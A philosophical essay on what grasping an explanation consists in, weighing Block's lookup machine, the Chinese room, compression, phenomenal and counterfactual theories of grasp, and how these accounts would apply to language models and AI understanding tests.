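In people, grasping an explanation and being able to reason with it usually go together, so human examples rarely separate the two. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses an imaginary machine instead. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour. A huge team of programmers records every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far.

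If someone asks Block's machine how faulty wiring burned a house down, it can explain, rephrase the explanation and say what would have happened if an arsonist had been waiting outside. In conversation, it seems to have all six abilities on Hills's list, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

His target is the view that intelligence, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He argues as follows:

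1. The machine has this capacity, at least for an hour.
2. The machine has no intelligence.
3. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

Something with no thoughts presumably grasps no explanations either, so if the argument works for intelligence, it works for grasp.

Block supports the second premise with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. The machine similarly echoes its programmers, but Block thinks it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because all it does is search a list. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing is needed for intelligence, and he allows that Martians could be intelligent with very different mechanisms from ours.

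The machine is also far too big to build. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. Daniel Dennett suggested that they could require an intelligent system to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the requirement is about what happens inside the system. He seems right, though because the machine would have to be so large, good answers across a wide range of topics are strong evidence that a system is not just a table.

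### Functionalist replies

Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a thought because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson accept that Block's machine doesn't think, but argue that it refutes only versions of functionalism that ignore everything between input and output. On their version, what people think now must depend in the right way on what they thought and learned earlier. In the machine, the conversation so far determines which list of replies to search next but doesn't affect what that list contains. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce.

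When the parent in the house example learns that the fault was behind the stairs, this belief leads the parent to a new conclusion about why the fire cut off the upper floor. If someone types the same information into the machine, it moves to a branch where a programmer has already written the conclusion.

An inference is a step from one belief to another, and the machine takes no such steps. It is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that giving the right answers is enough for grasp, but not to the claim that being able to *infer* them is enough. Bourget's version of the inferential theory requires inference-like links between mental states, which the machine lacks.

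In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but he thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block discusses one shortcoming in that behaviour, which is that the machine can't comment on events that happened after its programmers finished their work. He replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't comment on recent events either.

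### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle used a thought experiment, the Chinese room, to address a different question, whether manipulating symbols is enough for understanding what they mean. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. He receives questions in Chinese, follows the rules for matching and copying characters, and sends out answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. He doesn't understand the questions or his answers, and Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough.

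The rulebook can't be just a table like Block's if the questions can be of any length. Choi (2026) points out in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that someone could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, so a finite book must contain a procedure for multiplying. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that even the man and the book together don't understand Chinese, because they respond only to words and not to the things the words stand for. If the book instead controlled a robot that could find its way around Kowloon and talk about it, they think the whole system would understand Chinese, though the man still wouldn't.

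Searle's argument is about meaning, and people can know what an explanation means without grasping it. Pritchard's boy understands the words "faulty wiring" well enough to believe what his parent tells him, but he doesn't grasp the explanation. The man in Searle's room might be an electrician who could explain the fire in English, but he has no idea that the characters in front of him are about a fire. If Searle is right, a system that only manipulates symbols lacks even the boy's understanding of the words. Even if he is wrong, the system might understand the words without grasping the explanation.

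### Two ways to multiply

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table of the products of all pairs of them has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. A device that uses this table gives the correct product of any two three-digit numbers, but it can't give the product of 1,347 and 268.

A schoolchild can manage with the products of single digits and a few rules for carrying and lining up columns. To multiply 347 by 268, the child adds three products:

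- 347 × 8 = 2,776
- 347 × 60 = 20,820
- 347 × 200 = 69,400

The total is 92,996. With one more digit to multiply in each line, the same procedure gives 1,347 × 268 = 360,996.

Choi estimates that the single-digit products and the rules take about 800 bits to write down. The products of three-digit numbers need up to 20 bits each, so the full table of them takes about 16 million bits, or 20,000 times as much. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the table's entries by about a hundred, while the procedure stays the same. Choi uses this difference to define a system as *knowing* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit, and as *memorising* if its description has to grow with the number of answers.

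Now suppose the table covers every case that could arise, because both systems are inside tills whose keypads accept only three-digit numbers. Nobody could tell the tills apart by their answers. Choi's definition still separates them, but only by reference to numbers nobody can enter.

The tills also differ in how they would go wrong. Each entry in the table is independent of the rest, so changing one makes only one answer wrong. The procedure works out each product from the digits, so changing 7 × 8 from 56 to 54 makes about 124,000 of the 810,000 answers wrong, and correcting that one fact fixes them all. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, count patterned errors like the procedure's among the signs of understanding.

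But many children can carry out the procedure without knowing why the second line starts one place to the left (the 6 in 268 stands for 60). Newman calls this "plug and chug" reasoning. A systematic way of getting from the digits to the answer may be necessary for grasping why a product is what it is, but it isn't sufficient.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), proposes a view that distinguishes the two tills without considering longer numbers. On this view, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. They must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld is describing people, but by the same standard the procedure does better because it yields the same 810,000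 products from a much shorter description.

The length of a description here is the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of whatever must still be recorded given that hypothesis. A sequence of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only the rule and the first digit. If three digits break the pattern, the description must list those too.

Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole soundness proof for an exam. Such a proof shows that a system of logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the general strategy and the rules of the system, and can reconstruct the rest. Wilkenfeld thinks this is what understanding the proof consists in. He prefers this view to his earlier one, representation manipulability, partly because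 someone could also memorise how to correct every mistake in the proof. A good memory doesn't count against anyone, though. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he can also work out the products by repeated addition.

Queloz and Beckmann discuss the objection that compression doesn't always involve understanding. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records, by inventing abbreviations for recurring terms, without learning anything about the planets. Wilkenfeld answers a similar objection by saying that the kinds of compression people find useful usually improve their understanding. But the stenographer might find the abbreviations useful.

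Queloz and Beckmann have a better reply, which is that the stenographer's compression relies on patterns in Brahe's notation, while Kepler's relies on patterns in how the planets move. Only Kepler's version therefore helps anyone predict where Venus will be. This reply gives up the claim that understanding *is* compression. In their view, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related, and a good model makes compression possible because people don't need to store what they can predict.

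Compression can favour the wrong model even when it helps with prediction. A forecaster who relies on a barometer's needle has a shorter rule than one who knows what storms depend on, and the shorter rule works just as well in normal conditions. The second forecaster's model is worth its extra length only if the useful information includes what happens when someone moves the needle by hand. So we can't use compression to measure grasp until we decide which questions matter, and for understanding-why, many of those will be Grimm's what-if questions.

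### The ability or the state behind it

If grasp is the ability to give the right answers, the two tills have it equally, but they might not if grasp is the state that explains that ability. Queloz and Beckmann attribute an ability view to Robert Brandom, who thinks that mathematics students should practise making inferences until they master them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on.

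They themselves think that understanding is the state that underlies the ability. They argue that people need the concept of understanding to work out whom to trust and learn from. Nobody can watch a doctor treat every possible case, but a patient can ask her to explain a diagnosis. A good explanation suggests that she has a mental model that will also work in unfamiliar cases.

That is a plausible account of why people ask for explanations, but it doesn't settle what grasp is. An ability also extends to cases that haven't come up yet, so Brandom could agree that the doctor's explanation is better evidence than her past record. A better argument for the state view is that we often say people succeed *because* they understand. This is easy to make sense of if understanding produces the ability, and that view avoids Bourget's charge of circularity. Block similarly suggests that if some cognitive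 structure explains why intelligent beings respond sensibly, we should identify intelligence with that structure rather than with the capacity.

The two views also differ about people who temporarily can't use an ability. Suppose a fire investigator has a concussion and can't follow any train of thought for an hour. On the state view, she still grasps why the house burned down if the concussion hasn't damaged the relevant state. An ability theorist can say that she, like the sleeping investigator, keeps the ability but can't exercise it. Block describes capacities this way, as what someone would do if certain internal conditions held. But the boy could also explain the fire if his internal conditions were different, for instance if he knew about electricity. To distinguish the investigator from the boy, the ability theorist has to say that she already has what she will use when her head clears,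 which is close to the state view.

The state view has more trouble with someone who multiplies using many unconnected tricks. To multiply by 99, this person multiplies by 100 and subtracts the original number, so 99 × 34 = 3,400 − 34 = 3,366. To multiply by 25, they divide by 4 and multiply by 100. If they can't work out that 98 × 34 = 3,400 − 34 − 34, both views imply that they grasp less than someone who can.

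But suppose they have a trick for every number that ever comes up. On the ability view, they grasp multiplication as well as anyone, while on the state view, it depends on which states count. The tricks explain why this person succeeds, but the entries in a complete table also explain why the table succeeds. Defenders of the state view therefore need a further condition, such as a compact representation, thoughts that cause one another in the right way, or, as Bourget requires, a conscious experience.

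Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. Pure memorisation involves no understanding, and a compact model of how things depend on one another involves a lot. Freeborn calls the middle ground *fractured understanding*, in which success comes from many fragments that each work only in a narrow range of cases. On this account, the person with the tricks could understand multiplication a little, and would understand it better after noticing that the tricks for 98 and 99 are really the same.

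## Grasp as conscious experience

A person and a complete table of products can give the same answers, but Bourget thinks that grasp is a conscious experience, which the table lacks. He means *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to see red, be in pain or picture a beach. This is different from being aware of one's own mental states, since someone can be aware that they believe in free trade even if the belief doesn't feel like anything.

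According to Bourget's *phenomenal theory*, to grasp a proposition occurrently is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. The content of an experience is whatever it presents to the person who has it. Someone who looks at a red mug on a table has an experience with the content that something red is on the table, and so grasps that proposition. A standing grasp is a disposition to have such experiences when they are needed, so a fire investigator can keep her grasp of a fire while she sleeps.

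The idea goes back at least to 1910, when Bertrand Russell held that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything that makes it up. In the draft book *Grasping*, Bourget (2021) calls Russell's theory of acquaintance a central inspiration.

### What the clear cases have in common

In his later paper, Bourget treats "grasp" as a name for whatever natural feature best unites a set of clear examples, rather than analysing what people mean by the word. Biologists learned that whales are not fish by studying whales, and Bourget thinks philosophers should study grasp in the same way. In his view, intuitions help pick out the examples but cannot settle what grasp is, and he gives them no weight in far-fetched cases.

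In each of his four main examples, someone knows a fact and only later grasps it. Mary sees red and Tara sees a scale drawing of the Sun and the Earth, and both clearly have a new experience. The other two examples seem to fit an inferential theory better, because the people in them start to reason differently.

Annie loves animals and would never want to hurt one. She knows how cows live and how slaughterhouses kill them, can describe it all to anyone who asks, and regularly buys meat. Then she visits a slaughterhouse, learns no new general facts there, and becomes a vegetarian. Bourget explains the change in four steps:

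1. Annie sees the cows suffer and feels some of their misery herself.
2. Her feeling resembles theirs, so when she thinks about their suffering, an experience of suffering is now part of the thought.
3. Experiencing the suffering makes eating meat feel wrong to her.
4. People have a strong urge to avoid what feels wrong, so she stops.

On this account Annie's decision is rational, because she acts on reasons she already had and now has in a more effective form. Bourget admits he has no detailed explanation of the third step, which changes her behaviour. People who work in slaughterhouses see far more than Annie did, and presumably many of them eat meat. Bourget could say that they no longer feel for the animals, or don't call the feeling to mind when they eat. Either way, the experience's effect on behaviour depends heavily on what people do with it afterwards.

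Sue, the philosophy student who eventually solves the puzzle about a necessary god and the number of stars, is the harder case for Bourget. He thinks she works out the answer in inner speech, without any experience of gods or stars, but that she does experience the logical structure of the claim, which she could not hold in mind as a beginner.

One might object that the same processing could have happened unconsciously. Bourget answers that in people like Sue it is conscious, and that only someone who already believes experiences never cause anything has reason to think the consciousness has no effect. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that her grasp *is* the experience. Sue gained an experience of the structure and an ability to reason with it at the same time, and the experience might matter only because it brings the ability.

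Bourget also points out that suddenly getting an idea feels like something, while acquiring an inferential ability does not. I doubt this is strong evidence. A child who suddenly finds her balance on a bicycle also feels something, but that feeling is different from her ability to ride.

### How far experience reaches

One objection is that experiences are sensory, while much of what people grasp is abstract. Bourget replies that people experience more than sensory qualities. They can experience something as a person, as dangerous or as a cause, and not just as a coloured shape. As a rough guide, he suggests that experience extends to whatever our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about. This excludes viruses, electrons, galaxies and iPhones (people can experience an iPhone's shape, but not its being a genuine iPhone).

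Thought clearly goes beyond the limits of experience. Bourget replies that grasp does not, so those limits are an advantage for his theory. He adds that people often grasp a complicated thought only piece by piece, as when someone asks what they meant and they have to explain it. He also suggests that people may have many experiences they never notice, because they are using the necessary memory and attention for something else. This last suggestion makes the theory hard to test, since if someone grasps a proposition and reports no relevant experience, Bourget can say that they overlooked it.

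These limits matter for understanding why a house burned down. An electrician can picture a loose connection glowing and flames spreading from it, and perhaps experiences the connection as causing the flames. But Pritchard's boy could picture this too after watching a short film. The electrician also knows that doubling the current through the connection produces four times as much heat, and therefore knows why a wire that is safe for a lamp may not be safe for a heater. No plausible list of things people can experience includes current or resistance. The electrician's clearest advantage over the boy is therefore knowledge that, on Bourget's theory, the electrician grasps only in part.

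Bourget accepts results like this. He says that people who work with high-dimensional spaces picture two or three of the dimensions and use the formalism to tell which picture to call up. For example, they might visualise a vector's projection onto a plane. He thinks practice with symbols improves their grasp because it gives them more of these partial pictures.

### Degrees of grasp, and feelings that mislead

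Bourget at first explained away degrees of occurrent grasp by saying that people who seem to grasp something partially in fact fully grasp a slightly different proposition. The later paper drops this and counts a thought that P as grasped *to the extent that* it consists of experiences of close versions of all the constituents of P. Something is a constituent of P if nobody could experience P without experiencing it. For instance, nobody can experience a square next to a circle without experiencing squareness.

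Tara's grasp is partial in two ways. She cannot experience the Sun or the Earth as such, and although she can look at the drawing and think that the Sun is *this much* bigger, she experiences the proportion only roughly. The experience also has to be part of the thought. It would not help if Tara happened to glance at two unrelated circles while thinking about the Sun.

This is a clear improvement, but it has a measurement problem like the one Bourget raised for inferential theories. Nobody has said what makes one version of a constituent close to another. If a drawing gave the Sun 1.2 million times the Earth's volume instead of 1.3 million, the Sun would be less than 3% narrower. Tara's experience would probably be the same with either drawing, so it cannot be what ties her thought to the figure of 1.3 million.

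The objection that a feeling of understanding can mislead is easier to answer, because in Bourget's theory grasping P is experiencing P rather than feeling that one understands P.

A more serious worry is that something could have the experience without any of the abilities. Imagine a beaver that somehow experiences a complex proposition but could never reason about it. Many people would deny that the beaver grasps anything. Bourget compares it to a person so absorbed in a sudden revelation that they temporarily can't think about anything else. This person still grasps the revelation, and Bourget asks why it should matter whether the isolation is temporary or permanent. An ability theorist has a good answer, because the absorbed person has the ability to reason with the revelation and will use it in a minute, while the beaver never had it. Bourget also replies that the case is too far-fetched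 to count. This is consistent with his method, but a method that excludes such cases leaves few ways to show that experience is not enough for grasp.

### Matching experience to thought

McSweeney accepts that grasp depends on experience, but thinks the experience is only part of grasping. She begins with the murder of George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020. Derek Chauvin, a white police officer, murdered him by kneeling on his neck for over nine minutes. The video helped start protests across the United States, including in small towns where nearly everyone is white. McSweeney thinks that some of the people it moved to act already believed everything relevant about racist police violence, and that the video brought them closer to grasping it.

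She explains this with an idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who called it *fulfilment*. To fulfil a thought, a person has to do three things at more or less the same time:

- have an experience that presents something to them, whether by perceiving, imagining or hallucinating it
- think about something "emptily", with little or no imagery
- match the two, so that they take what they are experiencing to be what they are thinking about.

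The matching is itself an experience, more like seeing one thing as another than like judging that the two are the same. McSweeney includes the matching because people can have the other two parts without grasping. Her example is an expert on agave plants who learned everything from books without pictures. The expert can state that one species has wider leaves than another, but cannot tell which is which when she sees them side by side.

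McSweeney also has a different account of degrees of grasp. Each act of matching is all-or-nothing, but each new one can add to a person's grasp. Someone who sees that a table is made of wood can grasp this more fully by looking from other angles, feeling the grain, or imagining the table with a nick in its top. Full grasp would take every possible experience of this kind, so people hardly ever have it. The account works well for music, since hearing a song again often brings out something new. It is less convincing for the table, because a fiftieth angle seems to add nothing useful, and McSweeney leaves open whether trivially different experiences count.

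The Floyd case is weaker evidence than Annie's, because it is hard to be sure that the viewers' beliefs stayed the same. They may have learned something from the video about how indifferent Chauvin was. McSweeney thinks the viewers became angry because they grasped the situation better, not that they simply had an emotional reaction.

She uses two imaginary viewers to show that grasp is independent of truth. Emma believes that racist violence is widespread in American policing, and Jim believes that there are only a few bad officers. Both watch the video and match what they see to the thought that a police officer murdered George Floyd. Emma may then come to grasp her general claim better, and Jim his, although the two claims conflict. But Emma and Jim disagree partly about *why* such killings happen, and the experience can't settle that, because nothing in the video shows which of their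 explanations is right. McSweeney separates grasping *that* something is so from understanding why, so this is no objection to her account. It does suggest that fulfilment explains little of what the boy lacks when he is told about the wiring.

### Clear perception

A third version gives experience a larger role in understanding-why. El Shazly, in *The Clarity of Understanding*, identifies grasping with *clear perception*, a distinct kind of conscious experience with its own feel. El Shazly argues that grasping is separate from the abilities that usually come with understanding, and that it explains them. On this view, a student can reconstruct a missing step of a proof because she clearly perceives how the conclusion follows. Hills would say that her grasp consists in being able to do such things.

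El Shazly concludes that testimony cannot transmit understanding, because nobody can get a clear perception by taking someone's word. Boyd describes a baseball spectator who understands the pitcher's choice as soon as a companion mentions how good the batter is. This looks like a counterexample, but El Shazly could reply that the remark only prompts the spectator to perceive the reason for himself.

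Mistaken cases make it harder to say what clear perception adds. The owner of Grimm's unplugged refrigerator seems to see perfectly clearly why it is warm, but is mistaken. If this is clear perception, then clear perception must also be accurate to amount to understanding. If it only seems to be clear perception, the owner cannot tell the difference by introspection, so it is not obvious that the difference lies in the experience.

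Bourget disagrees with what he takes to be El Shazly's view that only perceptual experience is enough for grasp. He thinks imagination is also enough, because otherwise Mary would lose her grasp of red whenever nothing red was in view.

### Mary's child

Hu (forthcoming in *Synthese*) argues that all such theories are mistaken. He imagines that Mary has a child in the black-and-white room, and that the child believes ripe tomatoes are red because Mary says so. Mary can say that a ripe tomato without lycopene, its red pigment, would not look red to people outside, and that a red tomato would look black under green light. The child, who knows no science, doesn't know either of these things. Hu thinks Mary grasps the proposition that ripe tomatoes are red better than the child does, although neither of them has ever experienced red.

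Bourget's graded theory doesn't obviously help here. Mary and the child have watched the same black-and-white television, so both can experience the shape of a tomato and neither can experience its colour. A phenomenal theorist has to say that Mary is only better at reasoning about the proposition. More sympathetically, the theorist could say that Mary understands better than the child *why* tomatoes are red, but doesn't grasp any better *that* they are, since Hu's questions are about what makes tomatoes look red. This reply may save the theory as an account of grasping single facts, but Mary's understanding-why still has to be explained by what she can infer.

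In Hu's second case, *Mismatch*, Mary leaves the room and sees red and green tomatoes. She knows that ripe ones are red, but she takes the red ones in front of her to be green and the green ones to be red. Her experience of red tomatoes has not improved her grasp. This is a good counterexample to Bourget's original theory, on which the experience would be enough. His later version probably avoids the problem, because it requires the experience to be part of the right thought. Bourget describes a "cross-wired" person who has the right experience only when trying to think about something else, and denies that this person has a standing grasp.

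McSweeney's theory also handles Mismatch, since Mary fails to match. Hu answers with two more cases. In one, Mary correctly takes the tomato to be red only because a companion tells her, and in the other, only because she makes a lucky guess. He thinks neither would improve her grasp. So, he argues, McSweeney must require an ability to match reliably and without help, which is already an ability to reason about what would be the case if things were different. With this ability, for example, Mary would not link the thought about red tomatoes to the sight of a green apple. Hu concludes that the best phenomenal theory is a special kind of inferential theory.

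This argument has two problems. First, McSweeney need not accept the verdict about luck. She holds that if Mary, still in her room, dreamed of a red tomato and happened to match it to the right thought, Mary would grasp the proposition better without being any more justified in believing it. Second, the claim that Mary would not confuse the apple with the tomato is a counterfactual about Mary, and it doesn't follow that she reasons counterfactually. Similarly, a dog that reliably comes to its own name would not come to another dog's, but we don't infer that the dog has considered the possibility.

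### Physicists who cannot picture the theory

Hu's other main objection is that the phenomenal theory leads to scepticism. Nobody can experience very large numbers, or what Fermat's Last Theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems describe, so on this theory nobody could grasp them. Physicists could not have a good grasp of quantum mechanics either, however skilled they were at using it. Hu finds it more plausible that Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg grasped quantum mechanics well even if they could not visualise it.

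Some physicists seem to side with the sceptic. Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Hu replies that grasping a theory is different from grasping that it is true, or how it could be true. People can grasp a claim they know to be false, or even a contradiction. He reads Feynman as saying that physicists who grasp what quantum mechanics states still struggle to see how the world could be that way.

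Bourget would answer that physicists have a partial grasp, made up of whatever pictures and symbolic structures they can experience. That is less extreme than the view Hu attacks, but it ranks physicists oddly. Suppose one physicist has vivid and fairly apt images of waves and particles but often gets the theory's consequences wrong, while another gets them right with hardly any imagery. The first could easily have the more complete grasp by Bourget's measure. Bourget can still say that the second physicist's grasp is better for explaining experiments, because he distinguishes how complete a grasp is from how good it is for a purpose. But explanation is the purpose that matters for understanding-why, and the first physicist's more complete grasp serves it less well.

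### Hu's counterfactual account

Hu's own proposal is that a person grasps that p if and only if they mentally process p in a way that enables them to do relevant counterfactual reasoning about it. He doesn't give a full theory of relevance, which he thinks depends on context and comes in degrees, but he lists three kinds of question that are clearly relevant:

- If something else were true, what would follow according to p?
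- If something else were true, would p still be true?
- If something else were true, would we have good reason to doubt p?

One of his examples is the proposition that 0.999… = 1. A standard proof sets x = 0.999…, so 10x = 9.999…, and subtracts x to get 9x = 9. Someone who grasps the proposition can say whether there is a way to reach it without that subtraction, such as multiplying both sides of 1/3 = 0.333… by three. They can also say that if the proposition is true, a number can have more than one infinite decimal expansion, and that evidence of gaps in the real numbers would be a reason to doubt it. A student who has proved the theorem from axioms they don't grasp might be unable to do any of this.

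Necessary truths are a difficulty for Grimm's what-if questions, because nothing could have made such truths false. Hu partly avoids this problem by asking about reasons for belief, which can vary even when the truth can't. But his questions are so broad that they include ordinary inferences, such as finding a second proof or working out what a claim implies, and calling these counterfactual does not seem to add anything.

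Hu still gives experience a role, because some questions cannot be answered without it. Mary in her room cannot say how seeing a red tomato would differ from seeing a grey picture of one. The scale drawing lets Tara say how the Sun and the Earth would look to a giant who could see both. Someone who has watched the video of Floyd's murder can better say what it would be like to be the victim. On this account, Mary's grasp before and after her release differs only in degree.

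This way of including the cases that support Bourget may be too neat. Mary could answer the question about the tomato in words, by saying that it would have the look other people call "red". If that answer is not good enough, it seems to be because she can't imagine the colour. Answering the counterfactual question would then depend on the experience rather than on reasoning.

### Whether they mean the same thing by "grasp"

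The two sides may be talking about different things, in which case both could be right. Bourget uses "grasp" for what Mary gains when she sees red, and Hu uses it for what Mary already has and her child lacks.

Hu rejects this suggestion because of Mismatch, where he says Mary has the experience but her grasp does not improve. He concludes that the phenomenal theory is false, not just about a different phenomenon. The case shows that the simplest version of the theory fails even for the phenomenon it was meant to explain, but it doesn't show that there is only one phenomenon. Bourget's and McSweeney's later versions both require a link between the experience and the thought, and the suspicion returns with that requirement.

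One way to test whether the dispute is verbal is to describe the cases without the word "grasp". Everyone in the dispute can agree that Mary gains an experience of red on her release, that she could already answer more questions than her child, and that Planck reasoned well about things he could not picture. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call "grasp".

Bourget and Hu still disagree about which of these things depends on the other. In the 2021 draft, Bourget distinguishes *cognitive* grasping, which is tied to reasoning, from *phenomenal* grasping, and argues that the first is grounded in the second. He compares consciousness to a computer's central processor, and claims that people can reason robustly only with what they can experience. Hu treats the abilities as central and values experience because it adds to them. The dispute is substantive, but Hu's definition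 does little to settle it, because it requires people to process a proposition "in a way that enables" reasoning without specifying that way. Bourget could accept the definition and say that the way is conscious experience.

For understanding-why, the evidence so far favours Hu. Mary can explain why tomatoes are red without experiencing red, and the electrician's best explanations involve quantities that nobody experiences. Bourget can answer that both are conscious of something while they reason, if only the structure of their sentences, as Sue was. But being conscious of something is a much weaker requirement than experiencing what the explanation is about. It is also hard to test on people, because anyone who can reason well with an explanation is probably conscious of something while doing so.

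## What each account would require of a language model

Reasoning and consciousness are hard to separate in people, but a language model might be able to reason with an explanation without being conscious of anything.

A *language model* is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that learns from text to predict what comes next. Given "The house burned down because of faulty", it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During training, a program compares these predictions with the real text and adjusts the numbers to make the right token more probable. Developers then usually train the model further, first on examples of well-answered requests and then on people's preferences between answers (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). In mathematics and programming, they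 also reward the model when an automatic checker finds its answer correct.

Many current models accept both text and images, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. Software called a harness can let a model run code, search the web or edit files, and passes the results back to it. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between a trained model, the same model with tools, and a larger system that might include a person. A claim about what "the model" grasps could be true of one of these and false of the others.

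If we assume for the sake of argument that the model isn't conscious, the accounts set different conditions for grasp. Each relies on an assumption that is easier to make about people than about a model.

| What grasp is | What the model would need | What the account takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how one thing depends on another | Correct answers about what would change, including when someone interferes | Correct answers either amount to the seeing or show that it is there |
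| Cognitive control | The six abilities to explain and infer | The model draws conclusions and doesn't just write them down |
| A usable mental representation | An inner state it can alter to draw useful inferences | The state is about the world and not just about words |
| Recognition | The ability to pick out instances without another agent's help | The model thinks about the property, and its training doesn't count as help |
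| Explanatory knowledge | A true belief in the right explanation, formed by a reliable ability | The model has beliefs |
| Conscious experience | An experience with the explanation as its content | The model is conscious |

### Answers and conclusions

Grimm's condition would require a language model to say, for example, that forcing a barometer's needle down won't bring a storm, and to answer similar questions about other systems. If grasp is this ability, the model needs nothing more. If the ability only follows from seeing how one thing depends on another, a critic could say that the model answers correctly without seeing anything. But it is hard to say what the seeing adds even in people, so this is a weak reason to treat a model differently.

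Most of Hills's six abilities are things a model could do in text, such as putting an explanation in other words or giving the reason when asked. Drawing a conclusion is less straightforward, because a person who concludes from the needs of the poor that it is right to give to charity comes to believe it. A model might write "it is right to give" without believing anything. One could still say that the model had drawn the conclusion if it later relied on it, for instance by setting aside money for charity when asked to plan a budget. If drawing a conclusion takes more than that, Hills's account requires the model to have beliefs, as the knowledge accounts do.

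Hills also says that people can exercise this know-how if they choose, whereas a model usually answers because someone has asked it to. This is probably a minor obstacle, since people don't always exercise their know-how by choice either.

### A test for people and machines

Researchers have turned de Regt's account into tests that a machine could take. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) proposed that a machine has scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. In their test, the machine teaches a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the machine and the student separately. The machine counts as understanding the theory if the referee can't tell the two apart by the quality of their explanations.

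De Regt and three co-authors describe two problems with this test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024). A teacher who understands the theory could fail because the student is a bad learner, and a teacher and student who are equally wrong could pass. The researchers suggest testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions each time, and testing the teacher separately.

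Their own framework measures how well an agent A understands a phenomenon P by how far A:

- has a sufficiently complete representation of P
- can generate explanations of P that are consistent and fit the evidence
- can make a broad range of relevant, correct counterfactual inferences about P.

They propose to measure these with what-questions, why-questions and what-if questions respectively. For a mass on a spring, one what-if question is how the period, the time for one full oscillation, would change if the spring were four times as stiff. The period is T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k is the spring constant, which measures stiffness, so the period would halve. Another what-if question is what would happen if the spring broke. The formula doesn't cover that case, so the agent has to know when the explanation no longer applies. Barman and colleagues recommend questions whose answers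 are not easy to find, which makes it harder to pass from memory. They also suggest questions that nobody can answer yet, which scientists could mark later.

This framework avoids a difficulty with de Regt's original test of intelligibility because it uses counterfactual inferences as the test. The original test rules out exact calculations, but a language model performs a huge number of them to produce any word, even when it only says that a heated gas will push harder on its container. To apply to a language model, the original test would have to rule out only calculations with the theory's own equations.

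Barman and colleagues deny that understanding requires consciousness or any particular inner workings. They argue that teachers judge students by their exam answers and that machines should be judged the same way. Their first condition mentions a representation, but they interpret this loosely enough that internet access counts.

The comparison with exams is a good reason to test models, but it doesn't show that understanding is just passing tests. Exams work for students partly because students can memorise only so much and examiners know roughly how human minds work. A model may have read thousands of answers to similar questions, so the same mark could be weaker evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues distinguish performance that constitutes understanding from performance that is only evidence of it. Someone who thinks grasp is an inner state could use the same test and treat the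 results as evidence of that state.

### Words and the world

Wilkenfeld requires a representation of what a person understands. The parent in the house example has a representation of the wiring, but a model that learned from text might only represent how people use the word "wiring". Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether a match in structure could make a model's inner states represent the world. A street map works somewhat like this, since its lines are arranged like the streets. But the same pattern of lines might also match the cracks in a pavement, so something besides the match has to make it a map of the streets.

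To show why text might not be enough, Gomes and Shyam retell a parable that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, but has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't learn what the words mean, however good its predictions are. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues similarly that nobody could learn what a language means just by listening to the radio, and that models only read text in training.

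This last premise is no longer true of many models. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They add that most of this feedback still reaches the model as text, and that it changes the model permanently only if developers use it for further training.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that direct contact is unnecessary. People can use what they already know as evidence for further knowledge, and centuries of observation and experiment have gone into the texts that models learn from. Others say that a model's words can refer to things through the people who wrote those texts. Chen and colleagues compare this to how people today can refer to Napoleon without having met him, because they belong to a community of speakers that goes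 back to him.

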